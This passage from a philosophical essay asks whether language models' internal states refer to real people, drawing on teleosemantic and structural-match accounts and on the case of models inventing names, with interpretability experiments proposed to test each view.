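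They are more tentative about prediction on its own. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game may come to track the board, because this is a good way to predict moves. Adding images isn't enough, because a model that learns to match pictures with captions may have no reason to track anything beyond them.

On this account, two identical models could differ in whether their states represent anything, because that depends on their history. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to equal those of a trained one. It would answer every question about the baker's first job as the trained model does, but its states would represent nothing, because training had not selected them. A model could therefore pass all the tracking tests without referring to anything.

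In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) accepts that this extra training might in principle provide functions of the right kind, but finds it odd that such a minor procedure should separate models that represent the world from those that don't, since it isn't what makes today's models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive an output is and whether it has meaning are separate matters, and that a small change to a model's abilities can still introduce a new standard of correctness.

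Fiction makes the argument from prediction harder to apply to individuals. Training text includes many novels, and keeping characters apart helps a model predict a novel just as keeping politicians apart helps it predict the news. If prediction selects for tracking, it selects for tracking whoever a text is about, real or not. Training for factual accuracy does treat real and fictional individuals differently, because it requires answers about Prince to be true of the actual man, whereas answers about Mara only need to be consistent with the story.

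So tracking would count in favor of reference to Prince if training had strengthened it *because* tracking made answers about real people more accurate. Researchers could look for signs of this by comparing a model before and after such training. They could check whether the states that link a real person's names change, and whether disabling those states makes the model less accurate about that person. The tracking experiments help identify which states to examine, but they don't show how those states developed during training.

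They could also help with another uncertainty. In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states might be about the world but divide it up in ways alien to people. A state could then respond reliably to Prince without being a record of a person. If it followed him through changes of name, job and description, that would be a reason to think the model divides the world into individuals much as people do.

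### Facts or beliefs about the facts?

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) examines the same kind of theory but reaches a different conclusion about what training selects. It argues that the features of a model trained only on prediction represent which words tend to appear together (co-occurrence statistics), and that further training redirects these features towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their ratings of answers. Cojocariu (2026) makes a related objection in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world only second-hand, from the human raters.

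The disagreement is easiest to see when the raters are wrong. Suppose they all believe that Prince had a brother named Nicholas Carminowe, and they reward a model for saying so. The training is the same whichever function the relevant state has, but the state misrepresents Prince if its function is to carry information about him, and is accurate if its function is to carry information about what people believe.

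The second description is supported by the fact that the truth about Prince affected the training only through what the raters believed. But the same is true of a child who learns about Prince from a misinformed teacher, and we wouldn't say that the child's belief is about the teacher's beliefs. Critics might reply that the child has learned about many other things without a teacher. This objection is weaker against the robot models that Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, because their training selects states partly for leading to successful actions.

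Evidence that a model tracks an individual does little to settle whether that individual exists only in the text. People also organize their beliefs around individuals, including fictional ones. Many people know, for example, that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street. A model that represented only human beliefs would still need to keep track of whom each belief was about.

Tracking counts somewhat against the claim about co-occurrence, at least in its simplest form. If the name "Mara Quill" never appeared in training, the model has no statistics about which words accompany it and has to connect her with nursing as it reads. However, the general ability to make such connections could have developed as a way of capturing patterns in text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, such as understanding, without representing the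 world. If so, a model could be very good at following people through a text even though none of its states were about them.

### A match that explains success

Williams considers a different connection, in which the structure inside a system matches a structure outside it. Rats have place cells, each most active in one location. Cells for neighboring locations tend to be active together, so the relations among the cells mirror those among the places. A rat may use this internal map to plan a route.

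Researchers have found similar matches in language models. For example, the similarities among the vectors for color words partly match the similarities among the colors. But a match alone proves little. Distances among a frog's brain states might happen to mirror distances among asteroids in another galaxy, and this would have nothing to do with how the frog catches flies. The color vectors might match the colors only because they reflect how people use color words, which in turn reflects the colors.

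Williams counts a match between a system's internal structure and something outside it only if the system exploits that match. This means that later processing must be sensitive to the structure, and the system's success must depend on how well the structure matches the thing outside.

Mara's story shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose there happens to be a real nurse whose patients called her Wren and who opened a bakery and hired a man named Tom. The model's record of the story then matches her life. But the model would answer questions about the story equally well if she had never been born, because its success depends on the record matching the text.

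Patching experiments on tracking can therefore show that a model's answers depend on the links between its records, which is half of what Williams asks for. They cannot show the other half, that the model succeeds because those links match relations among real people.

Whether a model succeeds depends on its task, and on this account its task depends on its training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone notices. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed to name the capital, but it has correctly predicted what people write. A model trained only on prediction learns to predict what people write, whereas training for accuracy can give it the task of naming the actual capital.

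Even a model with only the second task might represent real geography as an intermediate step. It could work out the true capital and then adjust the answer to imitate a writer who gets such things wrong. To find out, Williams proposes changing a model's internal structure to match either the facts or the statistics of text more closely, and seeing which change improves its performance more. This works only where the facts and the statistics differ. For instance, texts probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, the capital.

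The closest experiment Williams discusses changed how two models represented the locations of cities. When researchers pushed the activations away from a city's correct coordinates, the models became worse at naming its country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. But the researchers scored the answers against the facts, even though the models had learned only to predict text. They also didn't vary how well the activations matched word statistics, which would have tested the rival explanation.

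A version for individuals would need a real person about whom texts are often wrong. Suppose most texts credit Prince with a song that another musician wrote. Researchers could take a model trained only to predict text, strengthen the song's link to either its real writer or Prince, and compare how each change affects the model's predictions across many passages. If strengthening the true link improved predictions more, the model would probably be relying on a record of who did what, and its tracking would be evidence of a connection to real people. This experiment is impossible with Mara because there are no facts outside her story for the text to get wrong.

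### When the model makes up the name

So far, the model has learned every real person's name from human writers. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask what happens when a name does not come from human writers.

They first defend the idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a photocopier. The name "Shakespeare" on a photocopy refers to the poet because the name on the original did, even if the page was copied by accident. A model writes new sentences, but it takes its words from human texts and is sensitive to what makes those texts intelligible. Its sentences can therefore have meaning in the same derivative way, even if the model has no beliefs or intentions.

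Lederman and Mahowald then present a problem for this idea. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald take the name to refer to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses.

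A second example goes further. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, gives names to its parts and uses the names to describe it. Here the named thing is new as well as the name. It exists only in the text, but it is as real as any other drawing, and a reader could point to it. Mara exists only in the text in a different sense, since there are words about her but nothing that they describe. (Lederman and Mahowald didn't test how reliably models can do either task. They assumed success to see what would follow.)

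These cases are difficult for an account based on inherited names. A chain of uses has to begin with somebody naming something, and here the model would have to do the naming. That seems to require a kind of intention that Ostertag doubts models have, while Mandelkern and Linzen left the question open.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four ways for human intentions to fill the gap:

| Whose intentions | Their objection |
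|---|---|
| People who rated the model's answers | Models without such training can probably do the task too |
| The model's makers | Another team could build the same model for a purpose that has nothing to do with conversation |
| The person who wrote the prompt | A random process could produce the same prompt |
| The reader | A reader could understand words that the wind had blown into the sand equally well |

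They find the last option the most promising, and it comes from Cappelen and Dever's emphasis on interpreters. The idea of a dominant source may handle "Marion Starlight" more easily, since a file's label doesn't matter. If the information under that name came from texts about Robespierre, the file is about him. This doesn't help with the drawing, which had no source before the model made it.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model itself may have intentions. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. The hypothesis that GPT-4 intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre is simple, and it predicts how the model would answer further questions about Marion. Anyone who finds interpretationism at all plausible should therefore count such cases as some evidence that models have intentions.

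Identity tracking matters here because the model may not have been describing Robespierre. One of its clues was that Marion wrote a famous pamphlet in support of the third estate. The best-known pamphlet on that subject was by Emmanuel Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. The model may have chosen Robespierre and made a mistake about him. Or it may have combined several lives into a typical revolutionary, in which case Marion is fictional, like Mara.

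Asking the model further questions would help decide between these explanations. If it consistently gave Marion Robespierre's birthplace, profession and allies, it would be hard to maintain that it had nobody in particular in mind. For an interpretationist, this kind of consistency matters most, and experiments on the model's activations would add little.

Those experiments would be more useful for finding out where the reference comes from. The neuron test described for an invented alias of Barack Obama would work here too. If interfering with Robespierre's neuron also removed the model's knowledge of Marion, the new name would be connected to an existing record, which traces back through human texts to Robespierre. A model could connect "Wren" to Mara's record in the same way, but the texts behind that record trace back only to the person who made her up.
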